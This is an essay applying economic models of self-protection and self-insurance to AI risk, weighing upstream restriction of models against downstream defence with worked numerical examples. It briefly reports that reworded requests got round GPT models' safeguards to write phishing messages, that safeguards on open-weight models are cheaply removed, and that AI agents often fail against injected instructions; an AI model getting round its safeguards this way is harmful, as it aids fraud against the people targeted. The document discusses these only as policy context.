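# Preventing AI Harm and Limiting Its Damage: Economic Models of Substitutes and Complements

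## Restriction, defence and what "substitute" means

Society can limit the harm from artificial intelligence in two broad ways. Upstream restriction limits which AI capabilities developers build or who gains access to them, through measures such as output filters, delayed release and limits on training. Downstream defence reduces the harm from a given capability once people have it, for example by patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or restoring services after an attack. Both cost money, and restriction also prevents any good the blocked uses would have done.

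Economists already have models of such choices, developed for people deciding how much to spend on alarms, safes and insurance. Applied to AI, these models address the fairly narrow question of whether society should restrict less if defence gets cheaper. The answer depends on how restriction and defence interact, and much of the confusion about it comes from the vocabulary.

### One phishing campaign, from model to damage

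Phishing means sending a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses spear phishing as its running example of a five-step causal chain. A developer trains a model that can write convincing personal messages (development). The model becomes available to users (diffusion). A criminal has it write emails to the staff of an arms company (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gains access to sensitive files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

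Restriction acts on development and diffusion. A developer can leave out a dangerous capability or train the model to refuse. It can also release the model in stages, or offer it only through its own servers, where it can filter requests and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call all of these capability-modifying interventions.

They use "adaptation" for any measure that acts later in the chain, and they sort these measures by the step each one comes just before. Avoidance makes the misuse harder or less attractive. For example, companies keep their employees' contact details out of reach, and courts punish offenders. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though it comes last in time, because its main effect is to discourage the attempt. Defence, in their narrow sense, lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, through staff training, tools that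 flag suspicious emails, or a rule that a colleague must approve access to the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after the break-in. Their example is a company that keeps some false documents on its servers, which makes the stolen material less useful to a buyer. The broader term, "downstream defence", covers all three.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, treat AI-made scams and fraud as well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which emails from a language model worked as well as emails from communications professionals. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, wrote messages aimed at 600 members of the British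 Parliament. Careful wording of the requests got round the models' built-in safety mechanisms, which were a restriction at the development step.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that roughly 9% to 20% of people fall for phishing in controlled simulations. If ten employees each get one message and decide independently, the chance that at least one falls for it is 61% at the low rate and 89% at the high rate. Cheap text therefore helps the attacker by increasing volume, even if each email is no better than a professional's. A company that cuts its rate from 20% to 9% through training still has a 61% chance that at least one of the ten is fooled, which is a reason to spend something on remedy. Handing the inbox to an AI agent is not a sure fix either, since agents in the same paper's benchmark failed more than 97% of the time under the worst configurations of their instructions.

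### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists divide the same measures differently. Self-protection is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance is spending that lowers the size of the loss if it happens. In *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010) credit both terms to a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. They give the example of a house, where a burglar alarm makes a burglary less likely and a safe reduces how much the burglar can take. Despite its name, self-insurance involves no insurer. A contract under which a company takes a premium and pays after a loss is called market insurance.

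The definitions also apply when the buyer is a whole society, although the word "self" is awkward there. Lohse and colleagues count police patrols as public self-protection and emergency medical aid as public self-insurance. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply both concepts to the security of countries, which usually cannot buy insurance.

Restriction is mostly self-protection, while defence can be either self-protection or self-insurance. Restriction mostly lowers the probability of an attack, since fewer criminals with a capable model means fewer campaigns, but it can also limit a campaign's size, as when a provider notices one after the first hundred emails and closes the account. In defence, a spam filter that blocks the attack lowers the probability of a break-in. A clean backup doesn't change that probability but lowers the loss, because the victim can restore what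 the intruder destroyed. Flood control divides in the same way. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) gives reinforced levees as an example of self-protection and reduced exposure in high-risk zones as an example of self-insurance, and a climate planner would call both adaptation.

Whether a measure is protection or insurance also depends on what one counts as the loss. The same paper pairs smoke detectors with fire-resistant construction, apparently as another example of protection and insurance. But a smoke detector lowers the probability of a death and the damage from a fire that has already begun, and does not stop a fire from starting. It is therefore protection if the loss is a death, and insurance if the loss is the fire. Bernardi and colleagues have the same difficulty with their chain, and advise fixing one specific use, harm or impact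 first and arranging the other steps around it. Even then, some measures will fit both categories. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, point out that certain health precautions reduce both the likelihood and the severity of illness.

The distinction is still worth keeping because, as *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts, greater risk aversion has a more robust effect on self-insurance than on self-protection.

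### A warning about "mitigation"

Climate economists have studied a closely related choice for far longer, and they call the upstream measure "mitigation". The IPCC's *Annex I*, the glossary of the UN climate panel's latest synthesis report, defines mitigation as human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases. Adjusting to the resulting climate is called adaptation. Disaster planners use "mitigation" for nearly the opposite. UNDRR's *Mitigation*, an entry in the terminology of the UN's disaster-risk office, defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, and notes that climate policy defines the term differently. Writers on AI use both senses. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by Bernardi or one of his co-authors, describes adapting to climate change to "mitigate" its harms.

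So a climate paper on the trade-off between mitigation and adaptation is about both restriction and defence, while a disaster-planning paper on mitigation is about defence alone.

### Substitutes and complements

Expected harm is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses. The marginal benefit of a measure is the expected harm avoided by adding one more unit of it, and the marginal cost is the cost of that unit. More of the measure is worth buying as long as its marginal benefit exceeds its marginal cost.

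Two measures are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal benefit of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has a 40% chance each year of a phishing attack that locks up its hospitals' records and costs $10 million, so expected harm is $4 million. Limiting access to the AI model would halve the probability, and good backups would halve the loss. Either measure alone reduces expected harm to $2 million. With both, there is a 20% chance of losing $5 million, so expected harm is $1 million. The measures are substitutes here because adding the second saves $1 million, whereas it would save $2 million on its own.

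A different pair of measures is a six-month delay to a new model's release and a filter that can recognise the model's emails. The hospitals need six months to install the filter. The delay alone mostly postpones the attacks and avoids $0.5 million of harm. The filter alone arrives after the worst of the harm has happened and avoids $1 million. Together they avoid $3 million, because the filter is ready on the day of release.

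| Measures in place | Harm avoided: access limits and backups | Harm avoided: delayed release and a new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Restriction only | $2m | $0.5m |
| Defence only | $2m | $1m |
| Both | $3m | $3m |
| Restriction's extra benefit once defence is in place | $1m | $2m |

The test is to add up what each measure achieves alone and compare the sum with what the two achieve together:

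interaction = harm avoided by both − harm avoided by restriction alone − harm avoided by defence alone

For access limits and backups, the formula gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and a negative result means they are substitutes. For the delay and the filter, it gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = +1.5, so they are complements. Because the formula treats the two measures alike, if backups reduce the value of access limits by $1 million, access limits also reduce the value of backups by exactly $1 million. It is therefore inconsistent to claim that defence makes restriction more valuable while restriction makes defence less valuable.

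"Substitute" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the example, backups cannot replace access limits, but they do reduce the benefit of having them.

### Three claims that get run together

Three claims about restriction and defence require different evidence: that both are worth having, that each raises the other's return, and that cheaper defence should reduce restriction. People debating AI policy often treat them as one claim.

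Two substitutes can both be worth having if the benefits of each exceed its costs. Access limits still avoid $1 million of harm after the backups are in place, so if the limits and the backups cost $0.5 million each, the country should buy both. The same applies to road safety. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* credits the fall in road deaths since about 1970 to seat belts, airbags and crumple zones along with enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Seat belts presumably save fewer lives where drivers are sober and slow, but hardly anybody sees that as a reason to do without them. When Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation "a crucial complement" to capability modification, they mostly mean that neither is enough alone. They argue that restriction gets harder as more developers appear, that safeguards fail, and that restriction blocks good uses as well as bad.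 None of these reasons requires one measure to raise the return on the other.

Economists call two measures "complements" when each raises the other's return. This holds only for the delay and the filter. Restriction and defence in general have no fixed relation of this kind, because each category includes very different measures.

The claim about cheaper defence is about how the best choice changes with price. If the access limits cost $1.5 million and backups cost $2.5 million, the best plan is the limits alone, for a net gain of $0.5 million. If the price of backups falls to $1 million, the best plan is backups alone, for a net gain of $1 million, because adding the limits would bring $1 million of benefit for $1.5 million of cost. In this case, cheaper defence displaces restriction. But if the limits had cost only $0.5 million, the country should have kept them however cheap the backups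 became.

With the delay and the filter, the same fall in the price of defence has the opposite effect, making a restriction worthwhile that was not worthwhile before. Suppose the delay costs $1 million in forgone benefits. If the filter costs $2.5 million, the country should do nothing, because no combination pays for itself. If the filter costs $1 million, the country should buy it and also impose the delay.

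Some economists use "substitute" to describe this response. Ehrlich and Yin call self-protection and self-insurance substitutes, meaning that, for a given amount of market insurance, a person who uses more of one uses less of the other. This describes what people choose, whereas the table covers only returns.

### The dispute in practice

Those who would rely mainly on resilience, society's capacity to adapt, doubt that restriction can last. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a prominent statement of this position. Bernardi and colleagues do not go that far, but they assemble much of the case. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A small team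 can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and users can get around the safeguards on closed models through prompting. Restriction also affects legitimate users, since removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to a terrorist but also to a student or a scientist working on a disease. On this view, the money should go to hospitals and power grids, which need protecting whoever builds the models.

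Those who would rely mainly on limiting access reply that defence is slow and uneven. Decades passed between broad understanding of the harm from smoking and measures to reduce it, as Bernardi and colleagues concede, and some damage from AI might be permanent even if the gap in defence is brief. Limits on the few most advanced systems may also remain workable after limits on any fixed level of capability have stopped working. Bernardi and colleagues want both restriction and defence, as does Helen Toner, whose "adaptation buffers" treat the time before a capability spreads as time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues treat defence as a substitute for restriction when they argue that adaptation would let society enjoy open models at less risk, and as a complement when they recommend staged release to give society time to adapt. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* calls the quarrel between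 free release and restriction "a battle of ideology rather than empirics", which seems fair, since there is little measurement of the costs of either side's preferred measures or the harm they avoid.

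## The basic model: cheaper defence lowers the best level of restriction

Most real choices about access limits and backups concern how much to do, not just whether to do it, such as how many months a developer holds a model back, how carefully it vets customers, and how many hospitals keep clean backups. In the simplest economic model of these choices, when defence gets cheaper, society should buy more of it and restrict less, though it should usually still restrict somewhat. This result depends on a handful of assumptions, and the model is useful largely because we can change them one at a time to see which ones matter.

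### Costs plus expected harm

Suppose society buys r units of restriction and d units of defence. Restriction lowers the probability of an attack, p(r), and defence lowers the loss if an attack happens, L(d), so expected harm is p(r)L(d). A unit of restriction costs a and a unit of defence costs b. The price of restriction includes the good that the blocked uses would have done. Society wants the lowest total:

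total cost = a·r + b·d + p(r)·L(d)

*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) sets out the standard version of this model, Ehrlich and Becker's, in which self-protection is the only measure and the size of the loss is fixed. Economists usually also assume that self-protection has diminishing returns, so each further unit lowers the probability of loss by less than the one before. The model above adds defence, which also has diminishing returns.

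A model needs only one variable to estimate how much to spend in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, weighs total spending on mitigation against the danger. He assumes that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger arises within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios in his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even with no weight on the welfare of future generations. The basic model needs both r and d to divide that money between restriction and defence.

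At the cheapest mix, a little more restriction neither raises nor lowers the total cost, and the same is true of defence. Economists call these requirements the first-order conditions:

−p′(r)·L(d) = a

−p(r)·L′(d) = b

Here p′(r) is the change in the probability of an attack per unit of extra restriction, and L′(d) is the change in the loss from an attack per unit of extra defence. Both are negative, so the minus signs turn them into benefits. At the best level of restriction, the last unit's reduction in the probability of an attack, multiplied by the loss from an attack, equals the price of a unit of restriction. At the best level of defence, the last unit's reduction in the loss, multiplied by the probability of an attack, equals the price of a unit of defence.

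The condition for restriction depends on L(d). More defence lowers L(d), so the same cut in probability prevents less expected harm. The size of this effect is p′(r)L′(d), which economists call the cross-effect. It is positive because both factors are negative. A positive cross-effect on expected harm means a negative interaction in harm avoided, so restriction and defence are substitutes here, as the access limits and the backups were.

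Preventing an attack saves less when attacks do less damage. In an example from Peter, a person faces a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce the chance to 35%. The payment lowers the expected loss by exactly 30, so somebody who cares only about averages is indifferent. We can extend Peter's example by supposing that a backup has already reduced the possible loss to 80. The payment then lowers the expected loss by only 24, so it is no longer worth making.

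The response to a change in price follows from the two conditions. If society buys some of both measures, the best level of restriction changes with the price of defence at the rate

dr/db = p′L′ / (p″L·pL″ − (p′L′)²)

where p″ and L″ measure how quickly the returns to each measure diminish. The top of the fraction is the cross-effect, which is positive. The bottom is positive wherever the mix is a stable minimum, because otherwise society could do better by putting more into one measure and less into the other. Restriction therefore moves in the same direction as the price of defence, and a fall in one means a fall in the other.

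Some defence, such as a spam filter, is self-protection and doesn't fit the formula neatly. If the filter stops a fixed share of the attacks that arrive, the algebra is the same, because the two effects still multiply. But Peter points out that measures that both lower a probability can in general be either substitutes or complements, and the delayed release and the new filter were complements.

### A worked example

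Suppose, using invented figures, that expected harm in millions of dollars is 100/((1+r)(1+d)), where r is the level of restriction and d is the level of defence. One unit of either is the amount $1 million buys at the starting prices. With no restriction and no defence, an attack is certain and costs $100 million. Raising restriction from 0 to 1 halves the expected harm, but halving it again requires raising restriction to 3, and a third halving requires 7. Defence follows the same pattern.

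Let H be expected harm. With this formula, the marginal benefit of restriction is H/(1+r) and the marginal benefit of defence is H/(1+d). When both prices are 1, the first-order conditions are H = 1+r and H = 1+d. Substituting these into the formula for harm gives H = 100/H², or H³ = 100. H is therefore about 4.64, and r and d are both about 3.64.

If the price of defence halves, the condition for defence becomes 2H = 1+d, while the condition for restriction is still H = 1+r. The formula for harm then gives H = 100/(2H²), or H³ = 50. H is therefore 3.68, restriction falls to 2.68 and defence rises to 6.37.

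| | Defence costs 1 | Defence costs 0.5 | Defence costs 0.5, restriction held at its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 3.64 | 2.68 | 3.64 |
| Defence | 3.64 | 6.37 | 5.56 |
| Spending on defence | 3.64 | 3.18 | 2.78 |
| Expected harm that remains | 4.64 | 3.68 | 3.28 |
| Total cost | 11.92 | 9.55 | 9.71 |

The last column shows a halfway step, in which the government responds to the lower price by buying more defence but leaves restriction unchanged. Defence rises to 5.56. The last unit of restriction still costs $1 million but now avoids only $0.71 million of harm, so the government loosens restriction a little. Attacks become more likely, which makes defence worth more, so the government buys more of it. These adjustments continue until restriction falls to 2.68 and defence rises to 6.37.

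Once society has finished adjusting, the probability of an attack has risen from 22% to 27%, but the loss from each attack has fallen from $21.5 million to $13.6 million. Expected harm falls by about a fifth, even though restriction has fallen by about a quarter. A government that loosens restrictions because defence has improved can therefore end up with a safer society, though not as safe as if it had kept the restrictions. In this example, keeping them would prevent another $0.4 million of expected harm, but would cost more than that harm is worth. The net loss would be small, with total cost rising by only $0.15 million.

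Restriction also declines slowly as defence gets cheaper. For any price of defence b, the best level is the cube root of 100b, minus 1. If defence costs a tenth of its original price, restriction is still 1.15, and it reaches zero only when defence costs a hundredth of its original price. The cube root comes from the formula chosen for harm, and restriction could fall much faster with another formula. The general result is that cheaper defence lowers the best level of restriction, but how quickly it does so depends on facts about AI that can't be derived from the algebra.

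### A fixed budget

Everything so far assumes that society can spend any amount on restriction and defence combined. An agency or a foundation usually has a fixed budget for the year, so spending more on restriction means spending less on defence.

Suppose the budget is $10 million and expected harm, in millions of dollars, is H = 100/(rd). An extra dollar spent on restriction then avoids H/r dollars of harm, and an extra dollar spent on defence avoids H/(bd). Harm is lowest when these are equal, which happens when r, the spending on restriction, equals bd, the spending on defence. The agency therefore spends half the budget on each measure, whatever the prices are. If a unit of either measure costs $1 million, it buys five units of each, and harm is $4 million. If the price of defence halves, the agency still buys five units of restriction but now buys ten of defence, and harm falls to $2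 million.

The cross-effect is still present, since the marginal benefit of restriction fell from 0.8 to 0.4, as the basic model predicts. But the marginal benefit of a dollar of defence also fell from 0.8 to 0.4. An agency that has to spend its money on one or the other compares only these two benefits, which are still equal. Without the fixed budget, a dollar not spent on restriction can go to schools or tax cuts, which do not become less valuable when hospitals get better backups.

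This example differs from the previous one in both the budget and the formula for harm. With harm at 100/(rd) and no fixed budget, halving the price of defence lowers restriction from 4.64 to 3.68. With the original formula, 100/((1+r)(1+d)), and a budget fixed at the $7.28 million that society was spending before, the same price cut lowers restriction from 3.64 to 3.39, compared with 2.68 when the budget is not fixed. So fixing the budget removes most of the effect, and using the simpler formula with a fixed budget removes the rest.

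A fixed budget can even reverse the effect. If the hospitals can use only four units of defence, the agency spends $4 million on defence and $6 million on restriction. When the price of defence halves, the same four units cost $2 million, and the agency can spend $8 million on restriction.

The version with a fixed budget fits a foundation dividing its grants between research on model safeguards and monitoring wastewater for new viruses. The version without one is a better guide to how tightly governments should restrict AI, because society as a whole mostly doesn't pay for restriction and defence from a shared budget. Much of the burden of restriction falls on developers who lose sales and users who go without a capability, and relaxing a limit on a model does not put money into a hospital's backup fund.

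### Layers that multiply

Many people who work on catastrophic risk take it for granted that prevention and defence both deserve money. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give this view a simple mathematical form. They treat extinction as the result of three failures in a row. Prevention fails, and a catastrophe happens (probability c). The response fails, and the catastrophe becomes global (probability g). Finally resilience fails, and nobody survives or the survivors never recover (probability e). Each of the later probabilities takes it as given that the earlier layers have failed, so

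probability of extinction = c × g × e

Suppose terrorists want to release an engineered virus. Keeping dangerous information away from them is prevention, early detection and containment are response, and isolated, self-sufficient refuges are resilience. Upstream restriction of AI is a form of prevention. Response and resilience are both downstream defence.

If c = 20%, g = 10% and e = 5% (again, invented figures), the probability of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves that probability. But cutting five percentage points from c reduces the probability of extinction to 0.075%, while cutting five from g reduces it to 0.05%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative changes and ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times for a given amount of money.

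They then argue for funding every layer, because the cheap improvements to prevention run out and at some point the next dollar does as much good in response or resilience. This is right, but only if returns diminish in a particular way, with each successive halving costing more than the one before. In the worked example, the halvings cost 1, then 2, then 4. If every halving of c cost $1 billion and every halving of g or e cost $2 billion, the whole budget should go to prevention.

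Splitting money between layers also makes sense only if the budget is large enough, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. With the worked example's formula and defence three times as expensive as restriction, the first $2 million should all go to restriction, and defence is worth buying only after that. Some layers may not be worth funding at any realistic budget. Their example is a large asteroid that has already struck. It is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, and the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

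The same product also makes the layers substitutes, for the same reason that the access limits and the backups are. Halving c removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, but only 0.025 points if g has already been halved. Halving c still removes as much risk as halving g, so the best division of a fixed budget between them need not change, as in the fixed-budget example. "Fund every layer" is advice about dividing a budget, and it is compatible with spending less on prevention when response gets cheaper, provided that the total can change.

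The three-factor product measures only the risk of extinction. For most AI harms the smaller losses matter too, and including them makes the early layers more valuable relative to the later ones. Suppose a contained catastrophe causes a loss of 1, becoming global adds 10, and extinction adds 1,000. With the probabilities above, expected harm is 1.4. Halving c now removes 0.7, halving g removes 0.6 and halving e removes 0.5, because prevention avoids all three losses while resilience avoids only the last. The layers are still substitutes, but halving the probability at each layer no longer has the same value.

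Multiplying the failure rates of layers can also understate the risk when the layers can fail together. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends layered defence for advanced AI and describes a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. An engineer who gave each mechanism a 1% failure rate and multiplied would get a 1 in 100 million chance that all four fail, but after the break-up the chance was that of the last switch failing.

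Layers of restriction on an AI model can share a weakness. A thief who copies the model's parameters escapes the output filter, the customer checks and the account closures at once, since all work only on the developer's servers. A hospital's backups don't depend on those servers. This seems a better reason to spread money between restriction and defence than the product alone, because it favours layers that fail for different reasons over a larger number of similar ones.

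Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions in which work on one layer directly changes another. In their example, a limit on travel during a pandemic strengthens the response but might slow research on a treatment, and so weaken resilience. It might also incidentally hinder terrorists. With these effects included, the layers are no longer guaranteed to be substitutes.

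### Assumptions that could reverse the result

The basic model assumes risk neutrality, which means it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million. A society that is especially averse to very large losses may value restriction at more than the expected harm it avoids, especially where defence cannot reduce those losses (see "Risk aversion and losses that defence cannot reduce").

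The model also holds attackers' behaviour fixed. The probability p(r) depends only on restriction, so attackers do not respond to how well their targets are defended. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) drops this assumption for a defender who invests in finding and repairing software flaws. The marginal benefits of that investment then include the attacker's response, and enough investment can make attacking not worthwhile (see "Attackers who respond to defence").

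The model does not include time. Restriction and defence both take effect immediately, so a delay cannot become more valuable because people build defences in the meantime (see "Restriction that buys time for defence").

The model also assumes that tighter restriction doesn't change the price of defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests hardening society with the same AI capabilities that create the risk, for example in tools that rapidly patch critical infrastructure. Blocking those capabilities for everyone would make the patching more expensive (see "When defenders need the restricted capability").

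Costs can also be linked in the opposite direction, with prevention making defence cheaper. Ihori and McGuire imagine an island that can build dikes against floods and stockpile food for when they come. Without dikes, it floods every other year, so the islanders must set aside 100 pounds of food in the single dry year to have 100 pounds ready for the flood. With six-foot dikes, it floods every sixth year, and they can set aside 20 pounds in each of five dry years. With fifteen-foot dikes, it floods every eleventh year, and they can set aside 10 pounds in each of ten. Higher dikes therefore make the stockpile cheaper to maintain. Under some assumptions about the islanders' attitude to risk, they should respond to higher dikes by storing more food, which is the opposite of what the basic model implies.

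Finally, the model assumes that a single decision-maker chooses both measures and bears every cost. In practice, developers, governments and victims each choose something and bear only part of the harm (see "Liability after harm and safety rules before it"). Even a single government can go wrong if it divides the work badly between agencies. Ihori and McGuire assign the dikes and the stockpile to separate agencies, and assume that stored food is available at a fair price, meaning one that matches the odds of a flood. The stockpile agency stores enough to leave the islanders as well off in a flood as in a dry year. The dike agency then sees no benefit in preventing floods and stops building, because it overlooks how much money its dikes were saving on food. Ihori and McGuire propose that the dike agency count those savings as a benefit of its work.

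## Risk aversion and losses that defence cannot reduce

The basic model assumes risk neutrality, but most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse society should buy more self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, than the basic model recommends. But restriction is mostly self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss, and a risk-averse society should not necessarily buy more self-protection.

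### Paying for protection and losing anyway

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) established this difference in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*. It arises because protection sometimes fails. Somebody who buys protection and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if they had not bought it, because the loss is just as large and they have also spent the money.

A person with wealth of 100 has a 50% chance of losing 90. Economists represent her risk aversion with a utility function, which gives each level of wealth a score, and assume that she wants the highest average score. With logarithmic utility, every halving of wealth lowers the score by the same amount, whether from 100 to 50 or from 10 to 5. She can pay 5 for either protection, which cuts the probability of the loss from 50% to 44%, or self-insurance, which cuts the loss from 90 to 79.

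| | Wealth if no loss | Wealth after a loss | Chance of a loss | Average wealth | Certain sum she likes equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 100 | 10 | 50% | 55 | 31.6 |
| Protection | 95 | 5 | 44% | 55.4 | 26.0 |
| Self-insurance | 95 | 16 | 50% | 55.5 | 39.0 |

A risk-neutral person considers only average wealth and would accept either offer. The risk-averse person buys the self-insurance but refuses the protection, at least while she has no insurer (see "Insurance for AI harms"). Protection would halve what she has left in the worst outcome, which would still have a 44% chance of happening.

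How much a risk-averse person would pay to reduce the probability of a loss depends heavily on the starting probability. A cut of six percentage points lowers the expected loss by 5.4 wherever it starts, so a risk-neutral person would pay up to 5.4. The risk-averse person would pay only about 2.5 to go from 50% to 44%, but about 7.8 to go from 10% to 4%. When the loss is unlikely, she will probably have 100 to pay from, rather than only 10. Peter describes the general result, which Jullien and two co-authors proved in 1999: greater risk aversion raises self-protection only if the probability of loss is below a threshold. He adds that the threshold depends on people's preferences, which makes the result hard to test.

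Most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are far below 50%, so risk aversion probably favours more restriction to prevent one. Risk aversion favours less restriction only when a loss is both likely and ruinous, such as an attack that a small firm expects and could not survive.

### Prudence, timing and unreliable measures

In Peter's example, a person can pay 30 to reduce her chance of losing 100 from 65% to 35%. Suppose she starts with 200. Without the payment, she has a 35% chance of keeping 200 and a 65% chance of ending with 100. With it, she has a 65% chance of ending with 170 and a 35% chance of ending with 70. Her average final wealth is 135 either way, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, is also the same. The payment changes only the shape of the gamble, making the bad outcome less likely but more severe.

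Economists call people who dislike that change "prudent". Their utility function has a positive third derivative, as logarithmic utility does. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, conclude that "prudence and prevention tend to be opponents", contrary to the everyday meaning of "prudent". If a risk-neutral person would choose a level of protection that leaves a 50% chance of loss, a prudent person chooses less protection. If the risk-neutral choice leaves a lower chance of loss, risk aversion increases protection while prudence reduces it. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Mayrhofer and Schmitz, in *Prudence and Prevention*, combined data on risk preferences and preventive measures such as flu vaccination, and found that prudence reduced prevention among people at high risk, such as those over 60.

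These results assume that people pay for protection out of the same wealth that the loss reduces. If the person with wealth of 100 could pay the 5 a year earlier, out of a separate income of 100, she would buy the protection she refused before. Paying the 5 would lower her utility by 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, and the lower probability of loss would raise it by 0.14. Menegatti (2009) shows in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* that prudence increases prevention when people pay in advance. But Hofmann, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, finds that the older results hold again once people can also save.

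Restriction usually means that society gives up products and growth before any catastrophe. If people would have consumed those gains at once, Menegatti's version seems to fit better. If they would have invested them, restriction leaves society poorer when the catastrophe comes, and the older results apply.

Defence can also fail. Peter recounts work by Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg, who treated the effectiveness of protection as uncertain and found that risk aversion then had an even less predictable effect on protection. Unreliability can also deter a risk-averse person from self-insurance. Suppose the person in the table can pay 9 for a backup that restores the whole loss of 90 but works only half the time. The backup would raise her average wealth from 55 to 68.5, but she refuses it because she would have a 25% chance of suffering the loss, having the backup fail, and being left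 with 1. She would accept if the backup worked 54% of the time, so a hospital in her position should be willing to pay to test its backups.

### When defence can reduce only part of the loss

In the basic model, enough defence can reduce any loss almost to nothing. In practice, defence cannot reduce some losses. For example, a backup can restore a hospital's records, but it cannot help a patient who died while the records were locked.

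We can return to risk neutrality and split the original $100 million of harm into $70 million that defence can reduce and $30 million that it cannot:

expected harm = (70/(1+d) + 30)/(1+r)

Restriction, r, still reduces both kinds of damage, because an attack that never happens causes neither. Defence, d, now reduces only the first kind. When both prices are 1, the best level of restriction is 6.25. If the price of defence halves, the best level falls only to 5.73.

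| Harm that defence cannot reduce | Restriction when defence costs 1 | Restriction when defence costs 0.5 | Restriction when defence is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3.64 | 2.68 | 0 |
| $5m | 4.22 | 3.41 | 1.24 |
| $30m | 6.25 | 5.73 | 4.48 |

The first-order condition for restriction explains the pattern:

(1+r)² = 70/(1+d) + 30

However much defence society buys, the right-hand side stays above 30, so r stays above √30 − 1, or 4.48. Restriction and defence are still substitutes, since cheaper defence lowers restriction in every row. But halving the price of defence lowers restriction by 26% when defence can reduce all of the harm, and by only 8% when it cannot reduce $30 million of the harm. Even $5 million of irreducible harm justifies some restriction when defence costs nothing. In this model, any irreducible harm greater than the price of the first unit of restriction, here $1 million,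 does the same.

The case for restriction therefore depends on the type of harm. A bank can refund the customer after most card fraud, so the loss that defence cannot reduce is small. In an engineered pandemic, that loss could be very large, because many people could die before a vaccine was ready.

### Why compensation does not fill the gap

A government might try to compensate victims for the losses that defence cannot reduce. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, explain why this works only for things that money can replace. Roughly, they call something irreplaceable if its owner can't buy an equivalent, or wouldn't buy one even after being fully compensated. Their examples include family snapshots, good health and the life of a child. They distinguish the ransom, which is the most the owner would pay to keep the thing, from the compensation, which is the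 least that would make up for losing it. A person's ransom for her own life cannot exceed everything she owns, but perhaps no sum would compensate her for losing it.

One of their examples again uses logarithmic utility, and assumes that losing the thing is as bad as losing half of one's wealth. An owner with wealth of 100 would then pay a ransom of up to 50 to keep it, and would need 100 in compensation for losing it. Yet she would buy no insurance at a fair price, because insurance would move money from the outcome in which she keeps the thing to the outcome in which she loses it, and an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both.

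Cook and Graham's formula implies that she would pay about 0.69 to cut the probability of losing the thing by one percentage point, as if it were worth 69. An analyst who judged its value by how much insurance she bought would put it at zero. Parents care whether their child lives, but Cook and Graham point out that a household's demand for life insurance on a dependent child would be negative, because the child brings in no money.

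A compensation fund can replace lost income and damaged buildings, so it mainly offsets the $70 million. Cook and Graham also assume a large group of insurers whose combined wealth does not depend on the loss. When a catastrophe hits a whole society, the people who would have to pay the compensation are also victims.

### Spending to prevent extinction

If AI killed everyone, defence after the event would be useless and there would be nobody to compensate. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's reason for refusing protection would also no longer apply, since nobody would survive to be worse off for having spent money on it.

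Jones models a single danger, with a 1% chance that AI causes extinction at the end of a ten-year period if society spends nothing to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption. The best level of spending then satisfies

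share of GDP spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

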